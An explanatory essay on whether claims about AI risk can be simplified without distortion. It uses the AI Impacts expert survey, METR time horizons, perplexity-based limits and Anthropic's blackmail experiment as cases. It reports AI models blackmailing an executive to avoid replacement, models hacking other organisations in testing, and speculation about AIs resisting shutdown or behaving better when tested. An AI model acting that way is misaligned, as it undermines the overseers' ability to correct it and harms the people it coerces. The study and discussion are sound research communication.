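# Can AI risk be explained to the public both simply and correctly?

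## What the dispute is about

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent that harm. Some researchers in the field say they cannot put their main claims in plain words without making them false. In their view, the claims are true only with the conditions and doubts that bore a lay reader, and anyone who reads a version that leaves them out will believe something the evidence does not support.

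Critics call this an excuse. They argue that the main points are easy to explain, and that people who say otherwise are protecting their jobs, status and friendly relations with AI companies. Alfour (2026) makes a version of this charge against much of the field in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*.

A trade-off claim is the claim that making a text plainer always makes it less accurate. It is an excuse if the speaker makes it because it is convenient, and would make it whether or not it were true. People often come to believe what suits them, so a researcher who sincerely says that a subject is too complex to explain plainly may still be making an excuse.

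### The argument for AI risk

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large set of numbers until the system's output scores well on the tasks they set. A good score does not guarantee that the system pursues the aims its developers intended, and a system that pursues other aims is called misaligned. Almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has money and computers, so a misaligned system could have reason to resist correction even if nobody told it to. People can usually notice and repair the fault in a weak system. But several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A misaligned superintelligence could conceal its aims, plan further ahead than the people overseeing it and prevent them from shutting it down. Humans would then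 have lost control, possibly permanently. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, whether in this way or another.

Researchers have published several versions of this argument. One, reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), comes from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. They see the danger in a system that is misaligned and also tries to preserve itself, and they say that abilities in deception, programming and long-term planning would make it harder to contain. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably leads to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. The central phrase, "loss of control", also has no settled meaning. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), some authors use it for a failure of human oversight,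 others use it for AI systems that actively undermine that oversight, and many never define control.

Experts are unsure how well the evidence supports the argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judged that the systems of early 2026 posed no immediate risk of this kind, but that the likelihood, nature and timing of a future loss of control remained uncertain. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models of theirs had broken into other organisations' computers. Veiga (2026), in the Associated Press explainer *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, described those incidents and still found no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. Some people accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that it will kill everyone. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argued in May 2025 that causing human extinction would not be easy for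 an AI, and Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. A correct explanation of AI risk therefore has to convey both the steps of the argument and how unsure experts are about it, which is the harder of the two.

### Accuracy and legibility

An explanation is technically accurate to the extent that it leaves readers with beliefs, and a level of confidence in them, that the evidence supports. By this definition, checking each sentence separately isn't enough to judge a text's accuracy, because a sentence can be literally true and still mislead.

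The July disclosures show how a true statement can mislead. Three Anthropic models hacked into three other organisations during testing. Veiga adds that, as some observers noted, people had disabled some of the guardrails in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. A reader told only about the hacking may well conclude that the models got past all the protections of an ordinary commercial product, which goes beyond the facts.

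Simplification leaves out detail without changing the conclusion a reader should draw, while distortion leaves out or changes detail so that the reader draws a wrong conclusion. A journalist who omits the names of the three models has simplified. Whether omitting the guardrails distorts the story depends on what the reader wants to know. The omission matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the AI assistant at work is safe, but much less to someone who only wonders whether an AI model can break into a company's network. So an editor cannot tell which details are essential before deciding what readers will use the story for.

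The details most at risk of being lost are usually qualifiers, which are the conditions, numbers, time limits and degrees of confidence attached to a claim. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. Franzen reports that he gave this as a personal estimate. The number, the time limit and the word "personal" are all qualifiers, and without "personal" a reader may mistake one expert's judgment for a measurement.

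Changing people's minds is not the same as informing them, because accuracy includes how sure the reader is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event, which consisted of a talk and a two-sided conversation. The question was about existential risk, which includes extinction and also permanent disasters that leave survivors. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if advanced AI development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, and the people who had known least about the subject moved furthest. The event clearly persuaded its audience, but we can't tell from these figures whether it made them more accurate, because experts have no agreed estimate to compare them with. A reader test comes closer to measuring whether a message informs people. Readers restate the message and say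 what follows from it, and the tester compares their answers with the claim the author intended.

Public legibility is how well people without training can understand a claim, restate it and act on it. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others, so it helps to treat them separately, as understanding, reach and usefulness for action.

*meta on the simplest case for ai catastrophe* (Linch, 2026) lists faults that make introductions to AI risk hard to understand, including insider jargon and digressions on how the author's argument differs from everyone else's. An author can cut these without making the introduction less accurate, because newcomers don't need them.

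A claim's reach is the number of people who receive it in recognisable form, and it depends heavily on whether each person can restate the claim to the next. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, give the example of a warning that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate the AI industry strictly. As the warning spreads, it may shrink to "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and speeds up the work that the warning was meant to slow. Anthis and colleagues interviewed AI professionals and analysed newspaper articles and social media posts, but they did not measure this effect and offer it only as a plausible mechanism. The original warning was already short and plain, so any loss would happen in the retelling.

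How useful an explanation is for action depends on who is supposed to act. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while the problem is unsolved. This standard is demanding and concerns a few thousand people at most. A voter might understand extinction risk well and still not know which bill to support.

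A researcher who says that a claim "cannot be made accessible" may be right in one sense of "accessible" and wrong in others. For example, a careful two-page explanation can be easy to understand but never spread beyond its first readers.

### Four conflicts that the debate runs together

People on both sides talk about accuracy and simplicity, and then bring evidence about something else. At least four conflicts are involved.

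The forum post *KISS AI Safety* reduces the case for AI risk to four sentences: companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than humans, nobody understands how the machines work, the machines have so far been found to lie and manipulate, and if that stays true humanity will lose control of its future or die. The last sentence is conditional but gives no degree of confidence in its prediction. The dispute is over whether readers need that qualifier and, if they do, whether a fifth plain sentence could supply it.

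**Accuracy versus attention.** The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives Hubinger's number and attributes it to an Anthropic safety researcher, but doesn't say it was a personal estimate. Simplicity can't justify the omission, since "in his personal estimate" is four easy words, but adding them would have made the headline longer and less alarming.

Part of the dispute is about candour against respectability, where candour means saying in public what one believes in private, whatever the style. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recalls a dinner at which he urged people to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he or she was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within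 three years. The remark about Iran was simple and may have been true, but if Soares is right about what his companions believed, it misrepresented their main fear.

**Caution against urgency.** Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can lock in measures that do not work if they act too early and can leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. For example, a government may have to decide whether to keep AI systems out of critical infrastructure before anyone has reliable tests for misalignment. Better writing will not resolve this conflict over when to act.

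Evidence about one of these conflicts does not settle another. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their blunt book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. Soares admits that this evidence is filtered in some ways, and most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment. The result still gives some reason to think that blunt talk about extinction does not put serious people off, which bears on the conflict between candour and respectability. But the praise does not show whether the book's readers ended up with beliefs that match the evidence.

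Conversely, suppose an experiment found that most readers misunderstand a probability once a writer shortens the sentence around it. That would be a finding about simplicity, but it would give a policy adviser no reason to talk about nuclear material while privately worrying about superintelligence. Soares reports that people accuse him of trying to escape a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. That trade-off may exist, but an argument for it is not an argument that there is also a trade-off between accuracy and plain words.

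Scientific uncertainty does not make a subject hard to explain either. Veiga asks how reasonable it is to fear that AI could bring about the downfall of civilisation, and answers, "No one knows." This answer leaves out a good deal, including why experts disagree, but it does convey how unsure a reader should be, which critics say simplified accounts fail to do.

### Three positions

Some people hold that there is a real trade-off between simplicity and correctness. To support this, they have to name a particular claim and show that competent attempts at a plain version leave readers with less accurate beliefs than the technical version does. The comparison has to involve the same readers. A researcher will learn more from forty pages than from four sentences, but a member of the public who gives up on page two learns very little and may pick up something wrong. One failed attempt proves little,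 since the author may have written it badly.

Others hold that the trade-off is an excuse, but they need more than evidence of a motive to show it. A researcher whose friends all work at AI companies may still be right that a given sentence misleads, and someone who always pleads complexity will sometimes be right. The critics need a plain version that passes a reader test, which would show that the trade-off claim is false. They also need some sign that the speaker would have made the claim whether or not it was true, for instance that the speaker easily finds plain words when the message suits an employer. *KISS AI Safety* partly meets the first need. It reports that the four-sentence pitch worked when its author tried it on non-technical people, but does not report what those people believed afterwards or how sure they were.

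A third position is that the trade-off is real in some cases and exaggerated in others. This sounds the most reasonable of the three, but it is also the easiest to defend, because almost any result is compatible with it. To make it useful, its supporters have to say in advance which claims will be hard to state plainly. They might predict, for example, that shortening will distort a statement whose main point is a probability, such as a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade, more than the statement that developers cannot yet reliably check what aims an AI system has. Testing both statements on readers could then prove the prediction wrong.

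## What a technical claim loses when it is simplified

A writer can judge a plain version of a claim by writing out the technical claim in full, crossing out its qualifiers one at a time, and asking what a reader would conclude from the words that are left. Dropping a qualifier distorts the claim only if the reader would then believe something false. In claims about AI risk, the qualifiers worth checking answer six questions.

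| Question | What a reader may wrongly believe without the answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what did the researchers measure? | The result holds for all experts, or for all AI systems |
| Under what conditions? | The same thing happens in everyday use |
| Out of how many? | A few cases or replies represent the whole group |
| Compared with what? | The number is unusually high, or the suspected cause is the real one |
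| By when? | The event is close, or an old finding still holds |
| How sure is anyone? | A guess is a measurement |

Few claims need all six answers. A missing answer can also make a claim look weaker than it is, so both people who spread an alarming statistic and people who debunk it have to check for missing answers.

### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). All of them had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The group received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

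For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 48% gave this outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance. The median was 5%.

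Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 559 people, 13% of those invited, answered this question. The 48% who put the risk at 10% or higher are therefore about 268 people, or 6% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. Most of the other 94% gave no answer, so they can't be counted as disagreeing. The true share of the invited group could be anywhere from 6%, if all the missing researchers would have put the risk below 10%, to 93%, if they would all have put it at 10% or higher. Neither extreme is plausible, but anyone who applies the 48% to the whole group assumes that the people who answered resemble those who did not.

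By the spring of 2023, the result had become a slogan. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* collects several versions. Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the harms of technology, stated on his website that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar statement in *Time*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed the answer to more than 700 top academics.

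Harris's wording matches a different question, in which 162 people estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Sundin reports that half of them, 81, said 10% or more. Another 149 people answered a broader question, about AI advances causing the same outcome in any way, and their median was only 5%. A broad event cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen. AI Impacts suggests that the reversal is either noise, since different people answered the two questions, or the result of a known bias that makes specific stories seem more probable.

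The slogan leaves out several qualifiers. A reader who does not know that it describes only the people who replied will think it describes the whole profession. The word "extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which humans could survive. Neither of these two questions set a deadline, so a reader may assume the researchers meant the next few years, and may confuse their answers with Evan Hubinger's estimate, which covers a decade.

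Sundin's rebuttal is also flawed. He divides 162 by 4,271 and reports a response rate of 4%, which suggests that nearly everybody declined to answer. But the organisers had shown each version of the question to only a random part of their sample. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in the 2023 survey, which used the same design, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. For a random group of 162 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which makes it imprecise but still informative.

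The 83% who never replied are a better reason for doubt. AI Impacts gave a partial answer in 2023. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Worried researchers are therefore unlikely to have produced the median by signing up in large numbers. This evidence is weaker support for the slogan, which is about the share of people whose estimate is 10% or more.

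Later results changed the figure but did not overturn it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome was 38%, down from 48%. Grace and colleagues also asked three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment, and 41%, 47% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. "Half" is therefore the top of a range that starts at 38%. Other groups have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events).

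Researchers at University College London instead asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of some 3,700 answers named existential risk. She presents this as a corrective to the extinction headlines, but it does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about the misuse happening now.

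The wording of a survey question can change the answers enough to affect how seriously to take any of these probabilities. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on the wording of a question about existential risk from AI. Respondents to their own survey expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are almost the same. Grace and colleagues also note that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting in general.

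"Median 5%" is shorter still, and people misread it too. It means that if researchers are ranked by their estimates, the one in the middle gives disaster a 5% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) points out that it does not mean 5% of researchers expect disaster.

Someone who wanted to keep the qualifiers in the 2022 result could write:

Most of the AI researchers invited to a 2022 survey did not reply. Of those who did, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better than people would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for example by causing human extinction. These are guesses, because AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting.

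This is almost three times as long as Harris's sentence, but no harder to read. Campaigners can write such sentences too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build such systems, uses the lower 2023 figure of 38% and gives the year, the respondents, the wording of the outcome and the condition in one sentence.

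### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how AI models behave when their instructions or their survival conflict with an employer's plans. Each model played "Alex", an assistant that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The researchers told it to serve American interests. It could learn from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that same day with a system that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

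The researchers also ruled out honest ways for the model to avoid being replaced. Colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board couldn't be contacted, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, then ran 16 models 100 times each. In a second version, the company shared the model's goals and was simply replacing it with a better-performing model.

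| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and threat of replacement | Blackmail, with threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
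| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

VentureBeat ran the story under a headline about a blackmail rate of "up to 96%" against executives. The number is correct, but it was the highest rate among the 16 models, in a scenario that researchers had adjusted until it produced the behaviour. Someone who sees only the headline may conclude that an AI model with access to office email will nearly always turn to blackmail. The article also gave a range of 65% to 96% for leading models, which fits 11 of the 16 in the table. The rates for the other five ranged from 51% down to about zero.

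The most useful missing qualifier is that no model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals. A reader who knows this will not think that models blackmail people whenever they come across a secret. It also makes the study more worrying in one way, because it shows that the threat or the conflict caused the blackmail, not random behavior.

People who want to dismiss the study can also distort it, for instance by saying that Anthropic told its model to blackmail someone. The researchers never gave that instruction. When they told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail in 37% of the runs, down from 96%.

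It is not certain that the models were just playing along with an obvious test. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This suggests that the artificial setting may have made blackmail less likely. But Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so the comparison is not conclusive.

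At the time, the company knew of no such behaviour in real use. Anyone repeating that caveat now needs to say when it was made, because in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' real computers.

A short version can be fair to both sides:

Researchers created a fictional office scenario in which blackmail looked like an AI's only way to protect its goal and avoid being replaced. In that scenario, 12 of 16 AI models blackmailed an executive in more than half of the runs. None did when there was no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals.

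A news story has room for this context, and at least one outlet included part of it. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had set up the tests to force certain behavior from the models by limiting their choices. Neither the short version nor the study shows how likely blackmail is in a real office. Anthropic designed the study to find out whether models would ever resort to it.

### METR's time horizon

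A single number for how capable AI is would make public discussion much easier. The best-known candidate comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time:

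p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human expert needs, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is called the model's 50% time horizon. METR plots h against each model's release date, and it has risen steeply since 2019.

METR estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The figure refers to how long the task takes a person. When the AI succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster. People often misread such a figure to mean that the model can work alone for nearly five hours, and METR (2026) lists this misreading first in a January 2026 post on the measure's limits.

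The figure also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. If the same ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, its five hours would shrink to between three and seven minutes. Even the software tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can check the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found much weaker performance on "messier" tasks.

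The comparison with people is also easy to misjudge, because the experts METR times are new to the task and resemble a freelancer on the first day more than an employee who knows the company's code. The "50%" describes success across tasks of a given length, not the odds on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over the first group, but would need to know in advance which tasks belonged to it.

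METR's statement about Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the model's horizon. A reader who sees only the central estimate may believe that a model with a five-hour horizon is clearly better than one with a horizon of four and a half hours. One of the original paper's main authors, who also wrote the January post, thinks it makes little sense to care about gaps that small.

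He still stands by the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six to seven months. An error that stretched or shrank all the task times by the same factor would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. So the newest model's score, which attracts the most attention, is among the least certain numbers on the graph. The trend is more reliable, but any description of it also needs a date, because horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, doubling every three and a half months.

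For Claude Opus 4.5, one sentence can hold most of this:

> Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tidy software tasks that take an expert new to the project about five hours, though the real figure could be anywhere from two to twenty hours.

Simplifying the measurement is harder for newer models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so there is no trustworthy number to simplify for models past that point. The idea of a time horizon also becomes unclear as the horizon gets longer, because people who spend months on a project usually work with others, while METR's tasks involve no interaction with humans. METR thinks there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee for three years, or how much help it would need from a manager.

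### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another single number, this time as a basis for rules. He wanted AI companies to agree on common limits measured by perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a wider proposal. They want companies to cap how far AI can surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

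Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a passage in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token it gives a probability to everything that could come next. For a passage of n tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came first, p₂ to the second and so on, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

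Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and the formula gives a perplexity of 4, which represents the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every token in the passage a probability of 1 would score 1.

The Reuters headline *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) replaces all this with two familiar words, "model intelligence". A week later, Constantin (2026) covered the wider proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Someone who saw only these two headlines could easily believe that OpenAI can measure how much smarter than a human a model is.

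A perplexity score contains no comparison with people. Before using it to limit how far AI surpasses humans, somebody would have to decide which score corresponds to which level of human ability. The score also depends on the test passage, since a legal form is easier to predict than a poem. Two companies can compare scores fairly only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. The score also measures only how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts better is usually better at other tasks too, but a regulator cares about those tasks, such as whether the model can break into a computer.

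Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success, can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more capable models and still comply.

Explaining the measure itself is not the difficulty. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, does it in a few words, as a measure of next-token prediction. A version for people who have never heard of tokens could be:

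> OpenAI's chief scientist wants AI companies to agree on limits based on how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Models that predict better are usually more capable, but a model can become more capable without predicting text any better.

A member of the public can follow that and see the proposal's weak point. Whether the limit would still work depends on how closely prediction and dangerous abilities are correlated in future models.

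### Which losses a few more words repair

A few words would repair most of the losses in these examples. "Of those who answered", "in an invented office" and "about half the time" are four words each and require no technical knowledge, so a writer who leaves them out cannot blame the difficulty of the subject. But a headline has room for only one such phrase, not five, and an editor has to choose the one whose absence would mislead the most readers. For the blackmail study, that is probably the invented office. The choice is harder for the survey, because a reader who learns that most researchers did not reply may still think that the rest gave a forecast instead of a guess.

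Some qualifiers make sense only to people who already know an idea from statistics. "Only 162 people answered" misleads a reader who has not heard that the organisers chose them at random. Adding the word "randomly" will not help much if the reader does not know why we can learn more from a random group of 162 than from a self-selected group of thousands. Explaining that takes a paragraph, and a researcher can fairly ask for one, though the difficulty is a matter of space and patience.

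A longer explanation does not help when the knowledge is missing. Nobody knows how far to discount an AI researcher's 10%, how often models would blackmail people in real offices, or what a three-year time horizon would mean. The technical papers leave these questions open too. Expert readers are still somewhat better off, because the details of the method give them some basis for their own judgement. But a plain account can say "nobody knows how often this would happen in a real office" and be as accurate as the study.

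## Arguments that the trade-off is real

An expert's overall view of AI risk is harder to summarise than a single survey or experiment, because it combines many findings with a good deal of personal judgement. Four arguments suggest that any explanation for the public must lose some of that view.

### A short message cannot hold a detailed belief

A hypothetical expert gives a 60% chance that AI causes no catastrophe, 25% that it does harm from which humanity recovers, 10% that humans survive but permanently lose control, and 5% that everyone dies. One newspaper reports that she sees "a 15% chance of permanent loss of control or worse". A reader who knows nothing else might split the 15% evenly between the two outcomes it covers, and the other 85% evenly between the remaining two. Another newspaper prints "AI could kill everyone", with no number, and its reader might guess that extinction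 is as likely as not.

| Outcome | Expert | Reader of "a 15% chance of permanent loss of control or worse" | Reader of "AI could kill everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 60% | 42.5% | 30% |
| Recoverable harm | 25% | 42.5% | 10% |
| Permanent loss of control | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Extinction | 5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| Loss | 0 | about 0.12 bits | about 0.76 bits |

The last row gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p₁ to p₄ are the expert's probabilities and q₁ to q₄ are the reader's, the formula is:

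loss = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log₂(p₃/q₃) + p₄ log₂(p₄/q₄)

For the first reader, the four terms are about 0.30, −0.19, 0.04 and −0.03, which add up to 0.12. For the second, they are 0.60, 0.33, 0 and −0.17, which add up to 0.76. The total is zero if the reader's probabilities match the expert's exactly, and large if the reader thinks something is very unlikely when the expert thinks it is likely.

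Any simple message about AI risk leaves out some information. Four probabilities that add up to 100% contain three independent numbers, and a message with one number can convey only one of them. A real expert's view is far more detailed, and includes how the risk would change if governments acted, how soon each outcome might come, and how much she trusts her own estimates. A headline can't include all of this, and even a book would leave some of it out.

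The best reply is that short messages differ greatly in how much they lose. The first headline is a few words longer than the second and about as easy to read, but it loses less than a sixth as much. A reader who had heard nothing, and gave each outcome 25%, would be 0.51 bits from the expert. On these figures, "AI could kill everyone" leaves him worse informed than if he had heard nothing. False reassurance can be even worse. If a newspaper convinced its readers that a catastrophe was impossible, the loss would be infinite, because they would give no chance to events that the expert thinks could happen.

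The measure has limits. Suppose a third newspaper reported only "a 40% chance of some kind of catastrophe", and its reader split the 40% evenly among the three bad outcomes. The loss would be about 0.11 bits, slightly less than for the first headline. But this reader would put extinction at 13%, compared with the expert's 5% and the first reader's 7.5%. Someone who cares mainly about extinction is better off with the first headline, even though its loss is slightly larger. The even splits are also an assumption, and only a reader test could show what people conclude from each headline.

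### Trained judgement is hard to explain

Part of what an expert knows may not fit into any explanation that outsiders can follow. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill warned that people who know everything they say will become public may hide their real reasons and invent more presentable ones. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen starts from this warning in *Transparency is Surveillance*, but thinks experts may do something worse and stop acting on any reason they can't explain to non-experts. The public then loses the skill that made the experts worth consulting.

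One of his examples is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, its key measure was how small a share of its budget a charity spent on running itself. Donors understood this immediately, and it seemed sensible. But charities competed for good ratings by cutting staff and other internal costs, and beyond a certain point the cuts made them worse at their work. Many people who knew the field objected to the measure, but their reasons were harder to understand than a percentage.

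The same thing could happen in AI safety. Suppose a researcher who has read thousands of records of a model's behaviour suspects, but can't prove, that it behaves better during tests than in ordinary use. If her company has to justify every decision to the public, she may keep the suspicion to herself and cite a test score, because anybody can understand a score. Nguyen thinks this happens because nobody can master more than a small part of human knowledge, not because the public is stupid. A world made up entirely of experts would have the same problem.

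But Nguyen's argument is about reasons, and an expert can state a conclusion plainly without explaining every reason for it. The researcher could say, "I suspect this model behaves better when we test it. I can't prove it, and some of my colleagues disagree." That is easy to understand and truthful about the strength of the evidence. Readers can't check her judgement, but most of them couldn't check it from a technical paper either. Nguyen also accepts that aggressive oversight may be necessary where the stakes are highest and there is good reason to suspect corruption, which is roughly how the field's critics describe AI safety.

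Another philosopher, Stephen John, went further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denying that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Moore (2018) sets out John's reasoning in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* before criticising it. On John's account, lay people who accept a scientific claim assume that they should believe whatever meets scientists' standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for the claims they hear to meet those standards. Many people judge the second assumption by a mistaken picture of how science works, so when they see how scientists really behave, they may decide that something has gone wrong when it hasn't.

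John's main example is climate science. In 2009 a collection of climate scientists' private emails became public, including one about a "trick" to "hide the decline". To outsiders this looked like fraud. Moore says that on closer inspection the emails showed no fraud, and that most of the controversy came from people misreading ordinary private talk. John concludes that scientists may "well-lead" the public, the benevolent counterpart of misleading it. They may hide uncertainties and gloss over complications if that brings people to the most accurate beliefs they are likely to reach. But he rules out what he calls "wishful speaking", which resembles wishful thinking except that the speaker passes the convenient belief on to others. *Scientific deceit* (John 2018) treats wishful speaking as a form of deceit and takes its main case from drug research.

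If John is right, a text that includes every doubt can leave readers with less accurate beliefs than one that omits some. That would be a real conflict between openness and accuracy, rather than between simplicity and accuracy. It wouldn't support a researcher who refuses to simplify and, if anything, would give her a reason to drop caveats.

Well-leading is also risky. Moore points out that it works only while the audience doesn't know about it, and only if the audience trusts the experts to begin with. He compares it to the attitude of American doctors in 1961, when 90% of those surveyed said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. He also thinks John overlooks how people decide whom to believe. Most people don't judge scientists directly but rely on politicians, newspapers or campaign groups that have looked into the matter for them. AIDS activists did this for many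 people, and may also have improved the science by learning enough to challenge the design of drug trials. Researchers can give such go-betweens the full technical case and everyone else a short one, without hiding anything from either.

In *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, the statistician O'Rourke (2018) thinks John's account suits settled claims that scientists want to pass on after reaching a consensus. He thinks it suits open questions badly, because the listener then needs to understand some of the reasoning. This is a more basic difficulty for explaining AI risk, because how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is an open question. Experts disagree about it, so a scientist who hides her doubts isn't leading the public towards a shared expert view.

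Several other philosophers have rejected John's conclusion. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, uses journalism to defend sincerity, transparency and honesty, and Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, opposes lying or concealing information to maintain trust in science. *Lying increases trust in science* partly agrees with John about the facts. Openness raises trust when the news is good but lowers it when the news is bad, so a lie may be the quickest way to raise trust. But the paper proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that they aren't shocked to find scientists in doubt. A plain account of AI risk can help a little with this by saying that experts disagree and why.

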